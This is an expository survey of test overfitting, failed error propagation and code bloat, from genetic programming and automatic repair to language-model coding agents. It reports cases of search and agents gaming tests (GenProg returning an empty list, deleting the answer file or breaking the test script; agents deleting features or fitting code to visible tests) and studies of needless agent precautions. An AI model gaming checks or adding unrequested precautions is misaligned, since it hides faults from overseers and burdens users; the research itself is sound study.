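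The fault may also show up later. If someone raises the limit in the fourth step from 12 to 30, the output becomes wrong for five inputs instead of one, although nobody has touched the faulty line.

### Deep errors in large expressions

Langdon, Petke and Clark took ten random expressions, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications, and replaced one randomly chosen part of each with another. They then compared the results before and after the change for 1,001 values of *x* between −1 and 1. In nine of the ten expressions, every result stayed the same. The exception was the change closest to the root, 47 levels down, which altered 26 of the 1,001 results by tiny amounts. The other changes were between 142 and 325 levels deep. The expressions had not been evolved and none of their constants was zero, so ordinary bloat can't explain the result. The computer stores each number with limited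 precision, and rounding removed the errors before they reached the output.

*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) repeated the exercise with integers because they don't need rounding. The programs had evolved for 1,000 generations to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. Langdon took one program from each of ten runs and replaced the value at every node, on every test, with a random number. Of these 9.7 million errors, 99.7% did not change the program's output.

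Adding just 1 to each value gave almost the same result, and the points where the errors stopped explain why. Among the small errors that stopped at the same point in all 20 tests, a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero, which gives zero however wrong the other number is. Nearly all the rest stopped at a function that looks up an earlier result and returns a default value for any invalid request, no matter how invalid it is.

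The 99.7% figure does not apply to ordinary software. The evolved programs had bloated to as many as 131,159 nodes, and most of the errors were in code that had no effect. Adding 1 changed at least one test result at 7.5% of the nodes in the smallest program, which had 771 nodes, but at 0.03% of the nodes in a program with 53,305.

### How often real faults disappear

Earlier studies of ordinary programs gave rates from under 10% to 78% for how often faults fail to reach the output, partly because researchers defined this failure differently and mostly used artificial faults. In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020), Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues studied 386 real bugs from six open-source projects. They ran the faulty and the corrected code on the same generated inputs and compared the internal values at matching points.

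They first ran single methods (named blocks of code that each do one job). In 258,372 runs, the fault was visible outside the method 53.8% of the time. In all the other runs it produced no wrong value, so there was no case in which a wrong value arose and then vanished before the method ended. In many of these bugs the mistake directly affected what the method returned, and in others the remaining steps didn't merge different values into one. With artificial faults instead of real ones, wrong values vanished in 3.7% of runs.

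Whole programs gave a different result. The researchers tested 22 bugs in the Closure Compiler, which shrinks JavaScript files, and in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%) a wrong value disappeared before it reached the output file. This percentage is rough because all 60 cases came from four bugs, and 41 came from just one. But *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (Langdon, 2024) reports a similar figure of about 10% for random edits to an image-processing program written in C. More than 53% of the edited versions compiled and produced identical output. Apart from errors the software itself detected, almost no wrong value that arose more than 30 nested function calls deep reached the output.

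These results suggest that errors rarely disappear within a single short method, but do so more often as they pass through more layers of a system. The Java figures may be too low, however, because somebody had noticed and fixed all 386 bugs, and people are less likely to notice a fault that rarely reaches the output.

### Checks closer to the fault

Tests that check only a program's final output are therefore weakest at selecting against faults in its deepest code. Adding more such tests helps slowly, while checking intermediate results helps much more, as the difference between 20% and 90% in the worked example shows.

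How close a check must be to a fault to detect it depends on the code. In the Fibonacci programs, each additional level of nesting hid 18% to 28% of the errors still visible. Langdon concludes that a check can be five to seven levels away and still detect most errors. That seems optimistic, because at those rates only 19% to 37% of errors would survive five levels. For Java, Jahangirova and colleagues advise against checking every step inside a method, since checks on what it returns would have caught the same real faults. They recommend checking intermediate results when testing a whole system. Unit tests already put checks close to the code by running small parts of a program in isolation, and Langdon and colleagues think programmers write them partly because deep faults are hard to detect from outside.

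Checks on intermediate values can reject correct programs. Schulte and colleagues note, in discussing their 35 sorting routines, that a test suite strict enough to reject all the harmless variants would also reject correct programs that someone might write later. For the inputs considered, the six-operation expression above only returns 2 if *x* is at least 37 and 1 otherwise. A programmer could replace it with a single comparison, but a test that required the intermediate value `x + 3` would fail the simpler program. Intermediate checks are safest where the task itself determines what a part should return, because a correct rewrite of that part's inner steps can still pass.

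## Overfitting to tests in evolved programs and automatic repairs

Test overfitting means passing the tests used for selection while failing on other inputs that the task covers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example in which a language model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model's function also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the standard tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed a larger set of tests that included decimals.

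A fixed test suite is easy to overfit because many different programs can usually pass it. A search that tries thousands of candidates stops at the first one that passes, and correct programs may be rare among those that pass. People also write tests with human mistakes in mind. Four tests may be enough for a sorting function if its author was trying to sort, but a randomly varied program might do anything on a fifth input.

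Researchers in genetic programming therefore often judge programs by held-out tests, which play no part in selection. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, evolved programs using 50 or 200 examples per task, and counted a program as a success only if it also passed 2,000 held-out tests. Genetic programming solved fewer tasks with 50 examples than with 200. The language model GPT-4o also solved fewer with 50 when it saw only the examples, but not when it had a description of the task in words. A small test suite is therefore a bigger problem when only the tests specify what the program should do.

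### Short programs overfit too

According to Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, recent work had clearly shown that removing bloat doesn't necessarily remove overfitting, or the other way round. The two might seem to be the same problem, since a program that memorizes its tests needs room to store the answers. Many researchers have also relied on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model is the one that takes the least information to write down.

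Langdon's multiplexer programs carried thousands of useless instructions and still gave the right output for every possible input. In the earlier example of finding the largest of three numbers, the correct programs and the wrong ones that pass the tests are all five lines long. Deleting a safety check that no test exercises makes a program both shorter and worse.

Overfitting may depend on how complicated a program's behavior is rather than on the program's length. Vanneschi and colleagues proposed separate measures of bloat, overfitting and this "functional complexity", and tried them on three curve-fitting problems. A follow-up, *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011), examined two measures of functional complexity, one based on how sharply a program's output curve bends. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, although one might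 help in extreme cases. These results come from curve fitting, where a program can overfit by following the noise in its data. Studies of automatic repair, which uses ordinary pass-or-fail tests, also found that short code can overfit badly.

### Repairing bugs by evolution

Automatic program repair is the closest precedent for coding agents that edit code until the tests pass. Its best-known early tool is GenProg, which uses genetic programming to fix bugs. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It looks for the fault among the statements that run during the failing tests. It creates random patches that delete statements or copy in others from the same program, since a programmer who got something wrong in one place may well have got it right in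 another. GenProg breeds new patches from those that pass the most tests, and once a patch passes them all, it removes any unnecessary edits.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, includes several absurd results, and the essay *The artificial life lesson* retells three of them. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's program deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score. In the third, a limit on processor time led to a program that slept forever and so used none.

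These stories show that a search can find such loopholes, but not how often it does. GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in widely used C programs, which suggested that it usually worked well.

### Few of the reported repairs were correct

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches behind that figure in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They applied each of the 414 patches, ran the patched program on the test suite's inputs, and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches gave the right output on every test input. The researchers studied those 110 by hand and found five correct patches, which fixed two of the 105 bugs.

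Most of the 414 patches thus failed the tests they had supposedly passed. The scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had ended without reporting an error, not whether the image was correct. GenProg had accepted 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them gave wrong output. For PHP, a programming language, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could pass by breaking the script that was supposed to test it.

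Of the 110 patches that did pass, all but six were equivalent to deleting a single piece of code or inserting one instruction that makes the program skip it. Qi and colleagues explain that often the only test that used the faulty feature was the one that failed, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. One such patch left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a check against oversized numbers in libtiff, which reopened a known security hole that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

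Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can do little except delete. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or removes a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements, without any breeding. They compared Kali with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order:

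| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passes | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others on both counts, so the more elaborate searches gained nothing on these bugs. In most cases the faulty program failed only one test, so a patch could raise the score only by passing every test, and the evolutionary search had no partial successes to guide it.

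Better tests didn't lead GenProg to correct patches either. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg can't express most of the correct patches, and stronger tests can only reject wrong ones. A later tool could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those patches.

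### Repairs checked against held-out tests

Judging patches by hand takes expertise and leaves room for dispute. Smith and colleagues used held-out tests instead, which let them study far more repairs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six homework programs from a beginners' course in C. Each assignment had two independent test suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly by computer, to run every branch of a model solution. They could then give a repair tool one suite and hold back the other to test its patches.

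Guided by the instructor's tests, GenProg found a passing patch at least once for 60% of the 778 programs that failed any of them. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches overfitted less when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests. But if a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

One of the faulty programs was supposed to return the middle one of three numbers. It went wrong only when the second number was the smallest and the first the largest, as in 8, 2, 6. GenProg repaired it using the six generated tests, and one of its patches included this rule:

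```
if second < first: return third
```

Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first. Its input was 2, 0, 1, for which the third number happens to be the right answer, so the patched program passed all six. But it now wrongly returned 8 for the input 6, 2, 8. Of the six possible orderings of three different numbers, the original program was wrong for one and the patched program was wrong for two.

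Such cases were common when the generated tests guided the repair. Those patches did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests did on the generated tests. The two suites were about the same size, and the generated suite covered every branch of the model solution, so test count and code coverage are not enough to judge a suite.

Trimming the patches made no measurable difference to overfitting, which agrees with the finding that bloat and overfitting can occur without each other. The researchers also combined several patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer. This didn't improve GenProg's results, because its patches were too similar to correct one another's errors.

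The students' fixes also overfitted, and the difference between their fixes and the tools' was not statistically significant. The students had seen how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves. They were beginners writing programs of a couple of dozen lines, so the result is weak evidence about professional programmers, but it suggests that overfitting doesn't require random edits. Lo, Le Goues and two colleagues also found overfitting in repair tools that derive patches by solving logical constraints.

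### The share of survivors that are wrong

A short calculation shows how a demanding test suite can still let through mostly wrong programs. Suppose that a share *q* of the candidates is correct and passes every test, and that each wrong candidate passes with probability *f*. Out of 1,000 candidates, 1,000 × *q* are correct survivors and 1,000 × (1 − *q*) × *f* are wrong ones. The share of survivors that are wrong is therefore:

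```
                             (1 − q) × f
wrong share of survivors = -----------------
                            q + (1 − q) × f
```

In the largest-of-three example, 6 of the 216 programs are correct, and 6 of the other 210 also pass. The tests reject 97% of the wrong programs, but half of the survivors are wrong. The table shows the result for other values:

| Share of candidates that are correct (*q*) | Wrong survivors if *f* = 0.05 | Wrong survivors if *f* = 0.005 |
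|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 83% |

Tests that work well for a good programmer can thus be of little use for a poor one. If 30% of the candidates are correct and a suite passes all of those but stops 95% of the wrong ones, about one in ten of the programs that pass will be wrong. If only 1% are correct, about five in six will be wrong. For the same reason, most positive results can be false when doctors test for a rare disease.

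GenProg's results resemble the bottom rows of the table, since 105 of its 110 passing patches (95%) were wrong. If wrong patches had passed only 1% of the time, that ratio would imply that about one candidate in 2,000 was correct. The rerun with stronger tests also fits the formula. If no candidate is correct (*q* = 0), every patch that passes is wrong, however small *f* is, and no patch passes a perfect suite.

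### Retrying until the tests pass

A developer can make a weak generator look better by letting it try again whenever the tests fail. Let *w* = (1 − *q*) × *f* be the chance that an attempt produces a wrong program that passes, and let *s* = *q* + *w* be the chance that it produces any program that passes. The first survivor might come on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on. Adding up the chances that it is wrong gives:

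```
w + (1 − s) × w + (1 − s)² × w + ... = w / s
```

This is the same share as before. The tests are equally lenient on every attempt, so retrying doesn't make code that passes any more trustworthy.

Retrying does make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for the chance of ending up with a correct program. In the simple case here, with up to *N* attempts, it becomes:

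```
chance of a correct program = (q / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

If *q* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.05, a single attempt gives a correct program 1% of the time, a wrong program that passes 5% of the time, and nothing that passes 94% of the time. With up to 50 attempts, the chance of a correct program rises to 16%, but the chance of a wrong one rises to 79%. Most of the failures that the developer would have seen are now hidden, because the wrong programs pass the tests. More attempts can't raise the chance of a correct program above *q*/*s*, which is 17% here.

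This assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, retrying makes the survivors worse on average, because the easy tasks drop out first. Stroebl and colleagues estimated the relevant numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on a set of short programming tasks called HumanEval. For 58% of the tasks, which they class as easy, 87% of the model's programs were correct. For the rest, only 13% were. In both groups they put *f* at 0.25. These values give the following results:

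| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unsolved | Wrong programs among those that pass on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| Later attempts | nearly 100% | up to 63% |

A program that passes its tests on the third attempt is therefore far more likely to be wrong than one that passes the same tests on the first. If the log records only the final pass, readers can't tell how many attempts the program took.

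### Retrying with language models

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on real programs as well as in their model. They took two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, selected programs with the original tests, and checked the ones that passed against much larger test suites that other researchers had built for the same tasks. They had at least 200 programs per task from each language model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

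The weaker the model, the larger the share of its survivors that failed the larger suites. Even with unlimited retries, many of the weaker models would be less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Much of the gap came from tasks with especially poor tests. Wrong survivors were also less readable on average than correct programs, for instance because they ignored variable-naming instructions.

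The researchers also asked when to stop retrying if attempts are free but wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

The measured rates are out of date because far stronger models have replaced those of 2024, but the ceiling on retrying follows from arithmetic and applies to any model. A better model raises *q*, which should make the programs that pass the tests more reliable. Iyengar found that it also raises *f*, the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. Across 17 models on HumanEval, *f* on the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual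 inputs, which small test suites rarely include.

The increase in *f* cancels part of the benefit of using a stronger model. Suppose a weak model is correct 10% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time. With the two values of *f* that Iyengar measured, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. If *f* had stayed at 1.5%, the strong model's figure would be 0.3%. A team that measures how well its tests work on one model's code can't assume they will work as well on the next model's.

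Adding more checks helps only if they catch different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter.

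HumanEval tasks need only a few lines of code. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies overfitting in real software, using 449 reported problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test based on the problem report, both with the same language model. The project developers' own tests served as held-out tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those (22%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. Some of these failures may be due to incorrect generated tests rather than overfitting, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

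The researchers then had each model revise its failed patches, or the tests, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed, but 14 (64%) were wrong. Of the eight correct ones, one had been correct before the revisions, which also broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five solved problems.

One would expect the jump from 22% to 64% if the easy problems had already dropped out. But a model revising its code, unlike one retrying blindly, can see the test and might fit the code to it, as current models sometimes do. To check this, Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Between 57% and 72% of Claude's newly passing patches were still wrong, depending on what other information the model received. Each figure is based on fewer than 20 patches, but the results don't suggest that seeing the test was the main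 cause of the wrong patches.

Finally, the researchers let the models revise their patches against the developers' own tests. Of the patches that then passed, 13 of Claude's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke other behavior that the projects' older tests checked.

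## What changes when a language model replaces random mutation

Some newer systems keep the breeding loop of genetic programming but have a language model write the new programs. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. For a mutation, the model reads the parent program, reasons about its method and proposes a specific edit. For crossover, it reads two or more parents and combines their ideas instead of swapping random branches.

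A coding agent in an ordinary repository is even less like genetic programming, because it edits a single current version instead of breeding a population of programs. Whether we should expect its code to bloat depends on how many of the causes of bloat in genetic programming still apply, and on how the model tends to edit code.

### Growth without selection

Random crossover adds as much code as it removes on average, so programs grow only if selection favors larger ones. A language model's edits may not balance in this way. If they make a program 1% longer on average, the program doubles in size after about 70 edits, even without selection.

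Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, compared people's and agents' edits in nine projects written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They went through each project's history, gave three agents the files as they stood at each point, and told them to take the next step. They then compared the results with what people had actually done next. The table counts definitions, which are named pieces of a proof such as lemmas, and the last column follows from the other two:

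| | Definitions added | Definitions removed | Additions per removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,618 | 4,913 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | 1,974 | 618 | 3.2 |
| Claude | 4,640 | 408 | 11 |
| Codex | 2,056 | 57 | 36 |

The agents hardly ever cleaned up, but they didn't make the projects grow faster per step than people did. People added 5,705 more definitions than they removed, and Claude, the most active agent, added 4,232 more than it removed. Each agent took one step at each point, so selection among rival attempts can't explain the lack of cleanup, although an agent may have tried and dropped some edits during its own session. Proofs also differ from ordinary software, and some of the human removals were probably reorganization.

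### Edits that are no longer blind

Crossover bias has no counterpart in agents' work because it needs a steady supply of tiny programs that fail, and a model asked to improve a 500-line program doesn't routinely return five lines.

The main premise of the protection argument, that edits land at random, also no longer holds. An agent that has to correct how a program reads dates will look for the code that reads dates. Its edit lands on working code and is just as likely to do harm no matter how much ineffective code the program contains. The agent can still break distant code that it hasn't read, but ineffective code doesn't reduce that risk either.

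Even early models' edits were far from random. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) compares them with random edits to the same software. With two of the prompts, the model produced 292 and 230 patches that passed all unit tests, while two kinds of random edit produced 166 and 91. The random edits were more varied and produced over 50% more distinct patches than the model did with one of those prompts.

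Because of this lack of variety, the counting argument may not apply to a language model. Long programs with a given score still outnumber short ones, but the argument also requires a search that moves freely among them.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, alter a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs steered a simulated agent around a grid with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". The researchers repeated this with 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains of edits. They recorded each program and its skeleton, which is its structure with the particular directions, sensors and actions blanked out.

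The model mostly repeated itself. In 87% of the chains it produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons, so more than 93% of its edits in those chains returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain had about ten skeletons. Random mutation, starting from the same programs, reached about 143 per chain. In one typical case, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

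The prompt's wording made a large difference. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Following the instruction does not fully explain this gap, since 300 small mutations could add up to a large change. The model also mattered. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 225 skeletons, while Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes stayed with one. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each pairing of model and prompt in that comparison, and the strongest current models may explore more.

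The experiment measured variety, not length, and it capped the depth of the randomly mutated programs, so it can't show which method makes programs longer. It does weaken the idea that code drifts evenly among all programs that work equally well. A model seems more likely to pull code toward the forms it writes most readily. Gyevnár and DeDeo found something similar in Lean, where agents' edits made unusual proofs more typical, as measured by a language model, while people's edits left them almost as unusual as before. If models do pull code this way, a program that is shorter than what the model usually writes should grow and then level off.

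### Deleting is riskier than adding

Removal bias has an analogue here. If an agent deletes a function that a test uses, that test fails, but if it adds a function that nothing calls, every test still passes. Changes that delete code should therefore fail more often than changes that add it, and discarding the failures should leave a surplus of additions. This is an inference from how tests work, and the available measurements support only part of it.

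*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models avoid deleting code. The study examined patches by five models for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from Python projects. It focused on the 197 tasks that involved deletions and that all five models had solved. On average, each model made between 65% and 72% of the developer's deletions. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the deletions but removed the exact line only about half the time.

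Often they kept the old code and added a condition that steers around it:

```
if new_case:
    handle_new_case()
else:
    old_code()
```

Ebrahimi and colleagues found this pattern in 29.0% of the patches that passed their tests and in 29.0% of all patches. Testing therefore didn't change its frequency, which came entirely from the models. Patches that removed or replaced the old code passed 85% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. This counts against the inference about removal bias, at least for single bug fixes. It isn't decisive, because a model may delete code mainly when it has correctly identified the problem, which would also make its patch more likely to pass.

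The researchers then took 34 tasks with large deletions and added a check that the old code was gone. Four newer models had passed the original tests in 63% of their attempts, but only 42% also passed this check. Some of the attempts that failed only the added check may have been good solutions, since the check assumes that the developer's deletion was necessary.

The habit of leaving code in place persists even when the task is only to delete it. On 200 such tasks, the best of 12 models succeeded 79% of the time and the weakest 18%. The habit seems to depend on training. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added examples of deletion to a small model's training data, the rate at which it left code in place fell by 13.9 percentage points, although the examples made up only 0.7% of the data. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) also reports few deletions by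 a language model, in this case one used to plant artificial bugs in code to see whether tests catch them. Deletions made up 15.3% of the bugs from a rule-based tool and 0.3% of those from a tool that used GPT-4o, though the second tool's instructions may partly explain the gap.

Agents do delete code when that is the easiest way to pass. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix any problems that a pull request introduced. When they worked alone, they commonly removed the new feature along with the fault. After the researchers added a check for deletions, the agents kept the feature and rewrote the code. GenProg's patches had removed features for much the same reason, because few tests used them. So the bias against deletion should hold only for code that tests exercise, and it can reverse for untested code, including a safety check that no test triggers.

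### Habits that training on tests rewards

A language model first learns to write code by imitating people, who give things meaningful names and split programs into functions. Its code should therefore be more readable than a program evolved by random mutation. Developers then train the model further on test results, which reinforces whatever helps its code pass the tests.

Precautions are a likely example. A crash during training makes the attempt fail, while a needless check for an impossible input carries no penalty. Suppose 20 kinds of precaution each prevent a failure in one attempt out of 200. Together they rescue almost 10% of attempts, which is a big advantage. Someone who had to maintain the code would leave many of them out, but a reward based on tests doesn't account for the effort of reading them.

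Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, complained in October 2025 that this sort of training leaves models "mortally terrified of exceptions" (errors that stop a program unless something handles them). His remark was an impression from using the models. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it and measures needless precautions in eight Claude and GPT models. Each of its 200 programming tasks has two versions. One includes a fact that makes some precaution pointless, and the other omits or reverses that fact.

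Even when the fact was available, the models took the precaution in 11% to 59% of runs, depending on the model. The precautions included extra checks in the code, backups, repeated testing and requests for confirmation. In tasks where the evidence ruled out a failure, the models still guarded against it in 30% of runs, compared with 39% without that evidence.

Runs with a needless precaution passed the tests almost as often as the average for all runs of those tasks (92.7% compared with 94%). Developers who rated a sample of passing runs would have accepted 38% of those with needless precautions as they stood, compared with 78% of the others. More capable models did not reliably add fewer needless precautions. Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest success rate and added the most.

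Luo and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so their results fit the explanation above but don't prove it. Training can also make code longer or shorter. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), GRPO, a widely used training method, has a flaw that lengthens a model's responses, especially wrong ones. But rewarding a model only through tools that analyze code for quality or security can lead it to write very short programs or none at all, because an empty file contains no faults.

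A model can also learn bad habits from mistakes in the tests used to train it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of tasks for this kind of training, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes every time, so training can reward it repeatedly. The model may then carry the habit into every project it works on, whereas in genetic programming the damage from a weak test stays within one population.

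### Growth in evolutionary runs

The most direct evidence on bloat comes from systems that put a language model inside an evolutionary loop. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) reports that in LLaMEA, a system in which a language model evolves search algorithms, code tended to get longer during a run, especially with GPT-4o.

Unlike random mutation, a language model can follow an instruction to simplify, which could prevent bloat, where programs grow without matching gains in score. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of LLaMEA. When the prompt was "Refine and simplify the selected algorithm to improve it", programs stayed roughly the same length or got shorter. The best-performing version combined this prompt with requests for entirely new algorithms, and its scores improved without bloat. Programs from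 the other versions often became bloated. Each version had only five runs, all with the same model.

Instructions also help keep models from changing more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) finds that models rewrite less when the prompt asks them to keep as much of the original code as possible. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases where someone had already fixed the reported bug. A prompt that told them to check first made such edits rarer, but it also made two of the models too cautious. When the bug was only partly fixed, one changed the code in just 19% of cases and the other in 6%.

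Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected the largest of these datasets, with 121 runs of about 100 steps each. It covers four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a space, and ten come from programming contests in which entrants write the best approximate solution they can.

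On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On the contest tasks, which began with large programs, the typical length hardly changed. Scores on the mathematical tasks improved too, so the growth there isn't necessarily bloat, but some of it may have been unnecessary. The researchers took 15 programs from partway through the runs and used an automatic tuning method to adjust only their numerical settings. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run.

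The models also kept restoring code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines repeated lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually within about five steps of the deletion. In one run, a setting went from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back twice. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share of repeats rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. This resembles the circling that Gurkan and colleagues saw without selection, so giving the models a score to aim for doesn't seem to prevent it.

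None of these runs was long enough to rule out serious bloat. The winning program was typically only four edits away from the starting program on the contest tasks and six on the mathematical ones, whereas some of Langdon's populations evolved for 100,000 generations. Cost is one reason the runs are so short. A typical run used 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) of input and about half a million of output. The contest runs used 2.8 times as much input as the mathematical ones because their programs were larger. Longer programs therefore cost more each time a model reads them, but this cost isn't part of the score that selects programs, so it limits growth only if someone responds to it.

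### Which predictions carry over

Test overfitting carries over in full to language models, because it depends on which wrong programs the tests accept, not on how those programs were produced. Pelleriti and colleagues checked for it on the contest tasks by rescoring 30 combinations of system and problem on the contests' private tests, which the evolutionary systems never used. In nine, the public score rose during the run while the private score fell. Five of these lost fewer than 50 rating points on the private tests, which may mean little, but three lost more than 200. The researchers write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, but their own counts (3 of 8, 1 of 7, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6) put three systems above that level. The choice of problem mattered more than the choice of system, though on one problem OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests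 while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

Properties that no test checks now depend on the model's habits instead of on chance. The guards around old code are an example, since they were equally common before and after testing. These habits should also vary less than random mutations do. Two companies that use the same model can expect similar useless code, whereas unrelated populations in genetic programming accumulate different kinds.

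Runaway growth of code that does nothing is a much weaker prediction when a language model makes the edits, because that growth relied largely on blind edits. Langdon's formula for where growth should end also has no obvious meaning for an agent that chooses where to edit. Agents are more likely to leave behind code that runs, or could run, but that the program doesn't need, such as fallbacks and repeated checks. This code is harder to remove safely than the inert branches in Langdon's programs, because someone must first establish that no user depends on it.

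The timing of code growth should differ too. Evolved programs grow mainly after their scores stop improving. If a language model's habits cause the growth, it should begin with the first edits and continue while the software is still improving, which would make it easy to mistake for progress.

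## What builds up in software that AI agents maintain

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for such growth by having an agent repeatedly extend its own program. It contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later the tool has to handle JavaScript and C++, search for patterns in the structure of code, rewrite what it finds, and finally handle three more languages.

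The agent starts each checkpoint with the new requirements and the files it wrote before, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code and has to build on that decision at later checkpoints.

### Measuring verbosity and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for spotting wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line counts as verbose if it matches a rule or belongs to a passage that duplicates another:

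```
             lines that match a rule or belong to a duplicate
verbosity = --------------------------------------------------
                          all lines of code
```

Structural erosion measures how far complexity piles up in a few functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which is usually one plus the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. Functions with a complexity above 10 count as complex:

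```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

           mass of all functions with complexity above 10
erosion = ------------------------------------------------
                     mass of all functions
```

In one problem with eight checkpoints, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The last version read them itself, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The function's mass rose about eighteenfold:

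```
checkpoint 1:  13 × √38  ≈    80
checkpoint 8:  92 × √240 ≈ 1,425
```

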